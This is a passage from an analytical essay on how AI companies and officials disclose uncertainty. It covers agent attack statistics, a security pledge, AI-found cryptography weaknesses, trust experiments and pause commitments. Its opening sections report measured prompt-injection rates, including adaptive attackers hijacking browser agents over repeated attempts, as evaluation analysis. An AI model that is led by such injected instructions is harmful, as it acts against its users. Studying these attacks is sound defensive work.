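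One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose that an agent always falls for attacks in 1 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. An attacker would then succeed in 1 percent of scenarios, whether they made one attempt in each or 100. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the 63 percent in the table. The success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the risk from repeated attacks, so developers need to measure and publish both.

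A reader also has to know what counts as an attempt. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. PYMNTS reports a 1 percent success rate for an attacker of this kind, which it describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. That rate is much more reassuring if it covers a whole series of attempts than if it applies to each one.

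An attack success rate that is accurate for a model in one setting can be badly wrong for the same model in another. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, both without safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, an adaptive attacker had no success in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that last figure to 57.1 percent, according to VentureBeat. WorkOS sells software to businesses and has an interest in the subject, but the figures it compares are Anthropic's.

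Safeguards also affect comparisons between models. Anthropic reported that 31.5 percent of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded with safeguards off. According to AgentShield's *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, this test used an adaptive attacker and 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. A buyer should check whether the safeguards were off in both tests before treating the fall from 31.5 percent to zero as an improvement in the model.

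Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they measure different things. Meta's filters cut attacks' success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. Anthropic's figure is far higher, at 31.5 percent, but it is for a browser agent tested without protection in environments it had not seen. A clear disclosure could read (with invented numbers): "In March, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario took control of our browser agent in 12 of 400 scenarios, with all safeguards on."

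### The Secure by Design pledge

Attack success rates describe how a system performed. In May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked companies for promises about what they would do. Its Secure by Design Pledge is a voluntary agreement for makers of business software and online services. Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and the number later passed 250. Each agreed to work towards seven goals within one year of signing:

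- increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password
- reduce the use of default passwords
- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability, such as SQL injection
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products in good faith and report flaws without fear of legal action
- publish accurate and timely records of serious vulnerabilities
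- make it easier for customers to find evidence of intrusions

The signatories' goals concern things that a company can do or count, and no signatory promised that its products would be secure. Several of the goals assume that some attacks will succeed, including the one about customers' evidence of intrusions.

Some signatories made clear progress on the first goal. Amazon Web Services reported that more than 750,000 of its root users, the account owners with full control, turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. In November 2024, Google announced that it would require multi-factor authentication for all Google Cloud users during 2025. Google's announcement is easier to judge because its target is all users, while the Amazon figure does not show what share of root users still relied on a password.

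The pledge allows this kind of reporting. Most of its goals ask for "measurable" progress, but each company chooses its own measure, with no minimum. A company that raised the use of multi-factor authentication from 40 to 41 percent could claim success. Signatories are supposed to document their progress publicly, but CISA only encourages those that make no progress to tell the agency about their difficulties, so the public is likely to hear more about successes than failures.

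CISA also does not audit the results, and the pledge sets no penalty for missing a goal, though a false public claim about security can still break the law. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the officials who led the programme, left the agency in April 2025, weeks before the first signatories' year ended. A similar pledge for AI agents would be stronger if each company had to name its test, its starting point and its target when it signed, and then publish the result whether or not it met the target.

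### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Cryptographers also work with protection that might fail. Their security proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, but *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that how hard they are is still an open question. A new discovery can therefore weaken a trusted system even if nobody has changed it. In late 2026, AI models made two sets of such discoveries.

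ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist future quantum computers, are built on lattices, high-dimensional grids in which a secret is easy to find with the right key and very hard to find without it. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for very large keys. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the company still considered both standards among the strongest available, but the results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they use.

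The other discoveries are secret. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

The public received three statements within a week. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the lattice results. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the US standards, issued its statement on December 3. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI about the secret findings.

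| | Confidence | Uncertainty | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | The lattice attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" | The attack will probably improve soon, and nobody knows whether this will make the standards cheaper to break | Keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each use allows, and make schemes easy to replace |
| NIST | It "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" | Experts urgently need to reconsider how long older encryption will be adequate | "Aggressively accelerate" the move, starting with high-risk and critical systems |
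| Anthropic and OpenAI | The secret findings do not affect the new standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public" | AI is advancing quickly, and other laboratories may make similar discoveries | Follow the NSA's steps; both companies are moving their own systems by mid-2027 |

CIRG's statement is the most informative because it gives reasons that other experts can check. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack matters because it means that enlarging the lattices in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. CIRG also explains that bad news about the new standards is no reason to delay adopting them, because people who wait will stay on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

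NIST gave no reasons for its confidence. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no algorithms and that its confidence seems to cover only the lattice results Anthropic had published. A reader who had just heard about the secret findings could easily take "remains confident" as reassurance about those too. NIST also said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, which implies that it doubts the older systems more than it said.

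Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but did not say which cryptography. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. This is a reasonable way to avoid helping attackers, but it prevents outsiders from verifying that the threat is not immediate. The companies' deadline is better evidence of how seriously they take it. They had expected to need several years to replace the encryption in their systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, because anyone who connects to a public server can see which encryption it offers.

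The statements also describe the threat differently, though few readers would notice. The companies wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The US agencies wrote that they were not an "immediate and widespread threat", which would still be true if a few important systems were in danger now. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computers, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These descriptions can all be true. The NSA notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so an organisation in no danger today can still lose secrets by waiting.

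Readers had to guess at the rest. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and that people should assume the two most common kinds of older encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's list of algorithms that a widely used type of key was probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst read the same list and was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured the alternatives. Soghoian feared that hasty upgrades made in panic could take down important systems.

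Hurst added that, regardless of who was right, organizations should speed up the planned move and make sure they could change algorithms again without an outage. Otto (2026) likewise concluded in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to switch algorithms was a better measure of readiness than faith in any single one. CIRG's advice includes combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A hospital that does this properly keeps its records secret even if one scheme fails, so it does not need to predict which one an AI model will break next.

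## How people respond when uncertainty is admitted

Companies and officials often hesitate to admit doubt because they fear people will stop trusting them. But admitting uncertainty can affect at least four things: trust in the speaker, belief in the claim, willingness to use the product, and support for regulation. Suppose a bank tells its customers that criminals might trick its AI agent with instructions hidden in an email. A customer could respect the bank for saying so, think the agent less safe than before, leave it switched off, and want a regulator to look into it. If the bank counted only how many customers switched the agent on, it would conclude that admitting the risk had backfired.

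### Ranges and vague statements

Much of the evidence on trust and belief comes from experiments with official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about a number, such as how many people in the UK were unemployed. For unemployment, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

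The table gives the pooled results of the four online experiments. Each effect is relative to people who read nothing about uncertainty and is given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
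| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 71 percent of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague statement did. For the effect of a range on trust in the source, the figure is 51 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

Readers who trust the number less are not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who took 1,484,000 to be exact should trust it less after learning that it could be off by 71,000. The vague statement is worse because it leaves readers to guess whether the error might be a thousand people or a million. The experiments compared a precise statement with an imprecise one, so precision may matter more than whether the speaker uses words or numbers. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with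 substantial uncertainty", is closer to the vague statement.

Readers noticed when a number came with a range but paid little attention to the range's width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, readers thought the number was about equally uncertain, perhaps because few of them know how wide such a range normally is. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, and readers didn't seem to notice it. On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

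Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the statistic but not in its source. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that the participants came from 12 countries and that vague wording reduced trust in both the statistic and its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of those studies had individually found no effect.

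People can react in opposite ways to an admission of uncertainty even when the average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises older experiments in which between 25 and 49 percent of participants, depending on the study, saw a speaker who gave a range as honest and competent, while between 8 and 20 percent took the range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

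These results are encouraging for a statistics office but harder to apply to an AI company, which has something to sell and may be admitting that it cannot rule out a catastrophe. The BBC's readers already thought highly of the statisticians, and an unemployment rate that was really 4.1 percent would have made little difference to any of them.

### Trusting the speaker and refusing the product

Vaccine experiments have higher stakes and measure whether people would accept the product. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues showed representative samples of Danes and Americans different messages about a vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half from each country, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some messages were vague and reassuring, while others openly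 described the vaccine's features, either good or bad.

People who read about a vaccine's bad features became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An official who wanted the highest possible uptake that week would have had a reason to hide the bad features, but not to be vague about good ones.

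The bad features disclosed in this study were facts about the vaccine as well as sources of doubt, and it is reasonable to want a worse vaccine less. Reactions to AI disclosures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a company discloses that attackers often hijack its agent and sales fall, some customers may have made a better decision.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared whole messages instead of single sentences. The researchers took real official texts that promoted COVID-19 vaccines or a new nuclear power plant and wrote balanced versions, which included risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. For example, the official vaccine text called the vaccines "safe and effective", while the balanced one gave results from a typical trial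 and the frequency of side effects.

| | COVID-19 vaccine | Nuclear power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,928 unvaccinated UK adults, about a third of whom read a third version | 1,034 UK adults |
| Trust in the information (1 to 7) | Persuasive 5.28, balanced 5.39; no significant difference | Persuasive 4.70, balanced 4.92 (*d* = 0.17) |
| Trust in its producers (1 to 7) | Persuasive 5.16, balanced 5.28; no significant difference | Persuasive 4.35, balanced 4.63 (*d* = 0.20) |
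| Decision | No significant difference in willingness to be vaccinated | Less support for the plant after the balanced text |

In the nuclear study, people trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one and supported the plant less after reading it. The researchers had not asked about support for the plant beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support, the balanced text had lowered it, or both. They also changed several things at once, so the study does not isolate the effect of admitting uncertainty.

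Trials of messages about protective glasses and COVID-19 come closer to isolating the effect of admitting uncertainty. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025) reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less likely to say they would wear the glasses after reading how uncertain the benefit was. In Norway, one combination of plain language and a margin of error also reduced trust in the information, but the reduction in the US was smaller and not statistically significant. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (2021), people who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear the glasses, than people who read that it was high quality. Accurately telling people that evidence is weak can therefore lower their trust in the information.

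If these results carry over to AI, a developer that describes its risks fully will gain or keep a little trust but may lose some customers. The lost sales would show up in the next quarter's accounts, while the trust would matter most after something had gone wrong. A sales manager and a safety manager could therefore use the same experiments to give opposite advice about disclosing risks.

There is less research on support for regulation. An experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied the share of experts who agreed about an environmental policy, from 60 to 98 percent. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion that the scientists were colluding. If people react to AI the same way, a joint warning from all the large AI companies could persuade those who trust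 the companies and make everyone else more suspicious.

### Why the results conflict

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) looked for patterns in 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants. They sorted admissions of uncertainty into four kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What an AI company might write | Effect in the experiments |
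|---|---|---|
| Technical: a range or probability | "Between 4 and 40 customers will lose data." | Positive or none |
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | "We have not tested the model on tasks that last a week." | Mixed |
| Scientific: any finding may change | "New research could overturn this assessment." | Mixed, from few studies |
| Consensus: experts or evidence disagree | "Our reviewers disagree about whether the model is safe to release." | Negative or none |

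The review's table of studies contains an exception to each of the clearest patterns. In an experiment by Johnson and Slovic (1995), ranges increased trust but made the speaker seem less expert. In one by Wiedemann and colleagues (2006), expert disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were also small and used students. The distinction between ranges and disagreement is therefore useful but not always reliable. A later analysis of 43 articles, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), found that, on average, admitting limits to knowledge made speakers slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09), while expert disagreement had a slight negative effect (*d* = −0.12).

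Disagreement differs from the other kinds of uncertainty because it gives people evidence against the claim. When METR's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's report was inadequate for ruling out misalignment, readers learned that qualified people had found its case weak. It is reasonable to trust the report less after that. A company could avoid this loss of trust by keeping critical reviewers away, so an increase in trust does not by itself show that the company has communicated well.

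Another reason for the conflict is that researchers count different outcomes as success. Gustafson and Rice call an effect positive if it increases belief in a message, the credibility of its source, or willingness to follow its advice. By that definition, messages that openly described a vaccine's bad features had both positive and negative effects in Petersen's study.

People's existing views also matter, though not in every experiment. When van der Bles and colleagues tested migration statistics, people who disliked immigration and people who welcomed it reacted to a range in the same way. But in Kerr's studies of vaccines and nuclear power, the balanced texts gained trust mainly among people with neutral or negative views of the subject. This may be because a range around a migration figure doesn't support either side, whereas a balanced text about nuclear power mentions some of the drawbacks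 that opponents already have in mind. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar explanation in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected admissions of uncertainty to reduce trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports.

An admission of uncertainty also has to match the evidence. In late 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a clear statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one that stressed uncertainty. Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues showed different versions of the page to 2,989 US adults, according to LISAvienna, an Austrian life-science organisation. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that people who read the uncertain version trusted the agency less and were more likely to accept forms of science denial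 such as conspiracy theories. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, said that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

An AI company can also mislead people by exaggerating its doubt, perhaps to protect itself from blame. For example, it might write that "nobody can know" whether a model could help with a cyberattack when its engineers are almost sure that it cannot.

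### When a reassurance turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before anyone could find out whether the claim was true. In Dries, McDowell and colleagues' *When evidence changes*, 800 people read a fictitious announcement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then learned that the findings had changed. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which a vaccine turned out to work less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people who had first heard an uncertain message.

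These experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust little or not at all at first, and that people who admit it lose less trust if the news is bad. Two well-known cases of official reassurance had much worse outcomes than a questionnaire can simulate.

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. In 1989, a government working party under Richard Southwood judged that BSE was very unlikely to affect people. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but the public mostly heard the reassurance. In May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases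 of a new and fatal brain disease, variant CJD, which has since killed 178 people in the UK.

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote. They wanted to prevent an overreaction, but the inquiry found that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake" and that the public felt betrayed in 1996. It also found that the government had failed to explain the possible risk to the people carrying out the precautions, such as removing the most dangerous tissues from carcasses. A slaughterhouse worker who believes that beef is perfectly safe has less reason to cut carefully. An AI company that tells everyone its model is safe could likewise give the staff who monitor it less reason to be careful.

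A government commission on major risks met in the Italian city of L'Aquila on March 31, 2009, after months of small earthquakes there. According to the minutes, a leading seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. But in a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, said that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea that seismologists reject. He also agreed with the interviewer that residents could relax with a glass of wine. On April 6, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims testified that their families used to leave the house after a tremor, but had stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them.

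In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about how they had assessed the risk and reassured the public, though many newspapers reported that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

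The two cases show different ways reassurance can do harm. In Britain, the government lost trust after the claim turned out to be false. In L'Aquila, the residents who stayed indoors did so because they trusted the officials. A speaker who measured only trust would have considered the interview a success until the earthquake.

Neither case can prove that candour would have worked better. Nobody knows how the British public would have reacted in 1990 to a minister who said, "Beef is probably safe, but if we are wrong, people will die." People might have stopped buying beef and still not trusted him. The anger in 1996 was also partly about the deaths and the years of delay, which are hard to separate from the effect of the reassurances. The cases are famous because the reassurance failed. Few people remember the many official reassurances that turned out to be true, and a fair estimate of how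 often reassurance backfires would need to include them.

The experiments solve some of these problems because they randomly assign people to read different messages. But their participants lost nothing when the fictitious vaccine turned out to be dangerous. The cases and the experiments agree only on the narrow point that a speaker who has mentioned the possibility of error is in a better position when people discover the error.

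### What people think of AI companies

Very few experiments have tested how people react when an AI company admits a risk, and none of the studies above did, but a few related experiments are relevant. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in some cases, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. In this case, being less willing to rely on the system was an improvement. However, a doubt about one answer is easier to act on than a company's general warning that its chatbot can make mistakes, because the general warning doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

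Opinion polls show what the audience for a company's warnings is like, though they can't show how the warnings affect it:

- In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.
- Another Pew report from that year found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Asked about government regulation, 58 percent worried more that it would not go far enough and 21 percent that it would go too far.
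- Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.
- KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

These surveys are more than a year old, and AI has changed a lot since then, but they still illustrate why the four responses need to be measured separately. Many people use AI without trusting it, and many who use it also want more regulation, so a developer cannot take growing sales as evidence that people accept its account of the risk.

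Low confidence in companies could also affect how people react when a company admits uncertainty. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people mistrusted claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty. But it cites qualitative research suggesting that, where trust is already low, people may see disclosure of uncertainty as a way to avoid responsibility. Someone who distrusts AI companies might therefore hear "no safeguard is perfect" as an excuse prepared in advance.

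### Warnings as marketing or lobbying

Some people think AI companies' warnings are meant to benefit the companies themselves. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most capable American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X and called for a pause in development. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

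In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US midterm elections were weeks away. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her the companies seemed to want public favour and to set the terms of their own safety rules. According to the story, the companies also saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

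The critics suspect the companies of different things:

- **Keeping competitors out.** Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the companies were creating "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. By presenting themselves as the safest choice, they could attract investors and computing deals that smaller competitors need. His comments appear in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the same story.
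- **Changing the subject.** Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in war.
- **Spreading fear.** President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

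The companies replied that their behaviour supports their words. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Some evidence suggests that these warnings do not distract the public. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi describe three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These results do not fully answer Shoker, since legislators have limited time and could neglect military AI even if voters still cared about it.

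People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. The Associated Press notes that AI has been a major driver of US economic growth and that Trump has made deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of technology companies. If a financial motive is a reason to discount warnings, it is also a reason to discount reassurances.

### Evidence of sincerity

A company's behaviour is good evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be much more likely to behave that way than a self-serving one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

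odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour if sincere) / P(behaviour if self-serving)

Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving about safety. He believes 80 percent of sincere companies would call for regulation, but so would 60 percent of self-serving ones, because it makes them look responsible. Sincere companies are then only 1.33 times as likely to make the call, so hearing it raises his probability that the company is sincere from 50 to 57 percent. He also believes 30 percent of sincere companies would stop a profitable project for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of self-serving ones. Sincere companies are 10 times as likely to do this, so seeing it would raise his probability from 50 to 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a costly action is more convincing than a public statement.

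On this test, OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence the more the company gave up by pausing. A six-month pause that let a competitor take customers would be strong evidence, but a two-week pause while engineers waited for new chips would be weak, because a self-serving company could do the same and get good publicity for it. An outsider would therefore want to know when the pause began and ended, which training runs stopped, and whether the company used the computers for another model in the meantime.

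OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing development. A company that expects the others to refuse can offer to stop if everyone else does, without expecting to have to stop. But a sincere company might make the same offer, since pausing alone may not reduce the total risk much. The offer would be better evidence of sincerity if the company named its conditions in public and said how others could verify its own pause.

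People can also test their suspicions about a company's motives against what it does. A company that wants to keep competitors out would probably prefer rules with high fixed costs, such as expensive licences that small companies cannot afford, to rules that apply only to the largest developers. A company that wants to change the subject would probably talk about future superintelligence and say little about its own recent failures. Anthropic's August Risk Report fits that pattern poorly, because it disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers and raised a risk rating after cybersecurity incidents. Such disclosures are much more embarrassing than a general statement that AI is powerful, but they could still be partly strategic, for instance if the company thought the facts would come out anyway.

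Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps to judge whether it is sincere. If it warned legislators about catastrophe but told investors or customers that the same risk was negligible, at least one of the statements would be insincere. Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because misleading investors can be expensive. Internal messages would be better evidence, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit.

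Employees can provide evidence that their employer cannot. Coxon resigned from one of the most valuable companies in the industry, which makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote. His colleague's agreement suggests that he was not alone. But this evidence doesn't show why the company's executives issue warnings, since they can use a sincere employee's fears to attract investors. People who leave also differ from those who stay, so an anonymous survey of all staff would be a better guide to what they believe.

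Clear evidence that a warning is sincere would not show that it is accurate. The British ministers who said that beef was safe sincerely but wrongly believed it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fires, but those warnings can still be accurate. Someone who does not know why a developer is issuing a warning can look at the developer's test results and incident records, which would be equally informative whatever the motive for publishing them.

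## What can be promised when the outcome cannot

A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, but it is harder to say what makes a promise sincere when the speaker knows he may not keep it. Suppose a smoker promises his daughter he will quit, knowing that most attempts fail, as his last three did. His promise seems insincere if he expects to fail again, but if he is sure he will succeed, he seems to be ignoring the evidence.

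In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that the smoker can rationally believe he will quit, even against the evidence, as long as quitting is up to him and important to him. The smoker is deciding whether to quit, not just predicting it as an observer would. Good reasons for a decision, such as his daughter's worry, are different from good reasons for a prediction, such as relapse rates. Marušić also rejects the cautious alternative of promising only to try.

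Other philosophers give evidence a larger role. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that a determined person may demand more evidence than an observer would before concluding that she will fail, but that enough evidence should still change her mind. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) describe Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book and able to do it, but would keep putting it off if he accepted. They conclude that he ought to decline so that the editor can ask someone who will write it.

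Marušić's answer also helps the smoker more than it helps his daughter, who cannot decide for him. If she is choosing whether to let him move in with her newborn, she has good reason to look at relapse rates.

A frontier developer that promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind is in a similar position to the smoker's. Pausing is up to the company, though the temptation to continue will be strong. On Marušić's account, its executives can make the promise sincerely. But the public still needs evidence before relying on it, especially because a company is less of a single agent than a smoker. The executives may leave, and their successors may face pressure from investors who never promised anything. The account does not extend to a promise that nobody will ever misuse the model, because that is up to other people.

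### Five things a company can promise

| Promise | Example | What the company controls | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | "Nobody will use our model to build a weapon." | Only part of it, since attackers also affect the result | A failure, if it comes to light, but not success while the model is still in use |
| An action | "We will screen all public use of the model for weapons requests." | Nearly all of it | Whether test requests get through, and more with access to the company's records |
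| An effort | "We will work hard to make the model more secure." | All of it | Very little, unless the company names an amount of money, staff or computing power |
| A procedure | "An outside reviewer will read our risk assessment before each release." | Whether the review happens, but not what the reviewer finds | Whether the review happened, though not whether executives took it seriously |
| An action under a condition | "We will pause training if the model reaches capability C before we have safeguard S." | The pause, and usually the judgement about whether the model has reached C | Whether training stopped and whether C was reached, but only with inside access |

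A company can keep any of the last four promises and still cause a disaster, so the public needs a reason to think that keeping them will reduce the risk, and a way to check that the company is keeping them.

Conditional promises can be most useful when nobody knows yet what a future model will be able to do. But the company making the promise often decides whether the condition holds. If finding a particular capability would force it to stop a profitable project, it has a reason not to look very hard. It could reduce this problem by letting an outside tester decide, or by choosing a condition that anyone can observe, such as a date.

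### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where "scaling" means building larger and more capable models.

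In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not follow its own safety procedures. It could have kept that promise even if the procedures had turned out to be inadequate. When Anthropic replaced the commitment in February 2026, *TIME* magazine reported that the company had committed never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but the 2023 commitment contained no such guarantee.

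Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels", which helps explain the magazine's paraphrase. "Will keep" refers to a result, but "acceptable" does not mean zero, and Anthropic decided what was acceptable. The company gave up a promise to stop, which it could have kept, though someone who read only the word "guarantee" might think the promise had been impossible to keep.

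The commitment also had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund trace the exception's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if it only saw that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

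Anthropic made other changes before 2026, which it lists in the current policy:

- **October 2024:** It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. The shorter interval, it said, had made staff test often instead of thoroughly.
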